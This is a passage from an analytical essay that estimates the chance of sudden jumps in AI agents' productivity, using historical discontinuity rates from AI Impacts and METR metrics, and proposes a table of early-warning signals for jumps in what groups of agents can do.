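History gives another way to estimate the chance of a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked at 38 historical trends and measured how many years ahead of the past rate of progress each new record was. For example, if a record of 600 units had been rising by 2 units a year and reached 800 five years later, it gained 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

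They call a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years of progress, and robust if it clearly breaks with the earlier trend. Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) had at least one jump that was both large and robust. The first transatlantic telegraph cable brought over 2,000 years of progress in the speed of short messages, and nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. In AI, the strength of chess programs had no jump of even ten years from 1984 to 2018, and neither did image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a major contest in 2012.

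The 32 per cent is an upper bound, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate attempt to estimate the base rate, compared its list with AI Impacts' results and found jumps in about 42 per cent of the technologies that both covered. But that figure counts a broad category such as robotics as having a jump if any one of its many technologies had one. A better starting point is the average rate of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or about a 1 per cent chance per decade.

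This rate is hard to apply to multi-agent systems, partly because large jumps are more common in some kinds of measure than in others. AI Impacts found them in 11 of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six trends in a product's main performance. Of these six, the closest to labour productivity is cotton ginned per person per day, where Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 brought an advance equal to only 10 to 25 years of progress. This suggests that jumps are rarer in useful output than in whatever is easiest to count.

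Measuring jumps in years of progress gives odd results when trends are very slow or very fast. If output per hour normally grows by 2 per cent a year, doubling it in five years means 35 years of progress in five. With annual data, each year would bring only about seven years of progress, which is below AI Impacts' minimum of ten for a jump, so an explosion could count as a change in the growth rate instead. METR's time horizon grows much faster. At one doubling every four months, ten years of progress is a billionfold increase, so a new model could be far above the trend and still not count as a jump.

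Some past jumps came from crossing a threshold. For years aeroplanes became faster and flew further without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress in the speed of carrying a military load. Coordination among agents could have a similar threshold, which is a reason to put the chance of a jump in the output of large groups above 1 per cent per decade. For the productivity of a whole economy, the low base rate seems more appropriate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument for placing AI above the base rate, but treats the question as open.

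### Signals that would give early warning

Someone who had tracked the range of aeroplanes could have predicted the 1919 record. For AI agents, the most direct sign of a coordination threshold would be a rise in a group's output relative to that of a single agent using the same compute, especially if the ratio rose faster for groups of a hundred than for groups of ten.

METR's "expenditure horizon" is another candidate. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI system and a person would achieve the same amount of improvement. The AI system would achieve more than the person below that budget and less above it. On the NanoGPT speedrun, six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure includes the cost of experiments, so it would show whether a group produced more only because it spent more. METR tested agents working alone, but it could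 repeat the test with ten agents sharing one budget.

It also helps to ask people what they would give up to keep their agents. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would trade 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. If output is proportional to headcount, the agents make a team about 1.7 times as productive. On the same assumption, a tenfold gain should make people willing to give up 90 per cent of their colleagues. Anthropic's staff, asked more directly, told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The two groups used different models, but the gap between the results is so large that the trade-off question seems to give the more realistic estimate.

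| Signal | Latest reading | Reading that would suggest a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Group's output divided by one agent's, with the same total budget | About 1 for groups of three, with older models | Well above 1, and higher for 100 agents than for 10 |
| Output from ten times as many agents | 3 to 5 times as much | Close to 10 times, even in large groups |
| Four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone | 35% | Above 90% |
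| Expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun | Up to $3,300 | Tens of thousands of dollars, and higher for groups |
| Headcount that OpenAI's researchers would give up | 40% | 90% |
| Releases per developer, compared with no AI | 1.3 times | Rising as fast as the amount of code |

The readings in the last column are judgements. The first two signals are specific to coordination, while a better single agent could change any of the others. The number of releases would probably change last, because companies would first have to change how they test and approve software.

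Outsiders may also see signs of a jump late. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is clear only when the results include unreleased models. A jump in what groups of agents can do would probably also appear first inside a lab, but neither Anthropic's automation index nor OpenAI's monthly success rates compare groups with single agents.
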